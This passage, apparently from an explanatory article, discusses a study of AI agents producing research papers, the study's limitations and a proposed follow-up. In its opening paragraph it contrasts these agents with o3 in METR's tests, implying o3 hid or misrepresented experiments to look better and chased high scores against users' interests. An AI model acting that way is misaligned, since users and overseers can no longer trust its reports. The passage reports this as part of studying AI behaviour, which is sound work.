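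The agents also behaved quite differently from how o3 had in METR's tests. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a paper look better. The agents also dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. A habit of pursuing high scores against the user's interests therefore does not explain these failures, although a training target that never rewarded good research judgement still could.

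The study is limited. It included only two papers and five runs, and the reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the work. The agents had to produce a paper, so they could not report failing to find an answer. The core team was known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves rapidly. The study's co-authors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgement or the flexibility to change course.

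Training the same model against a reviewer that can tell good research from bad would help decide between the two readings. If the model's research improved greatly after a moderate amount of training, the main limit would have been the target or the evaluator. The automated reviewers in this study have not yet been shown to make that distinction, because none of the papers they reviewed were good.
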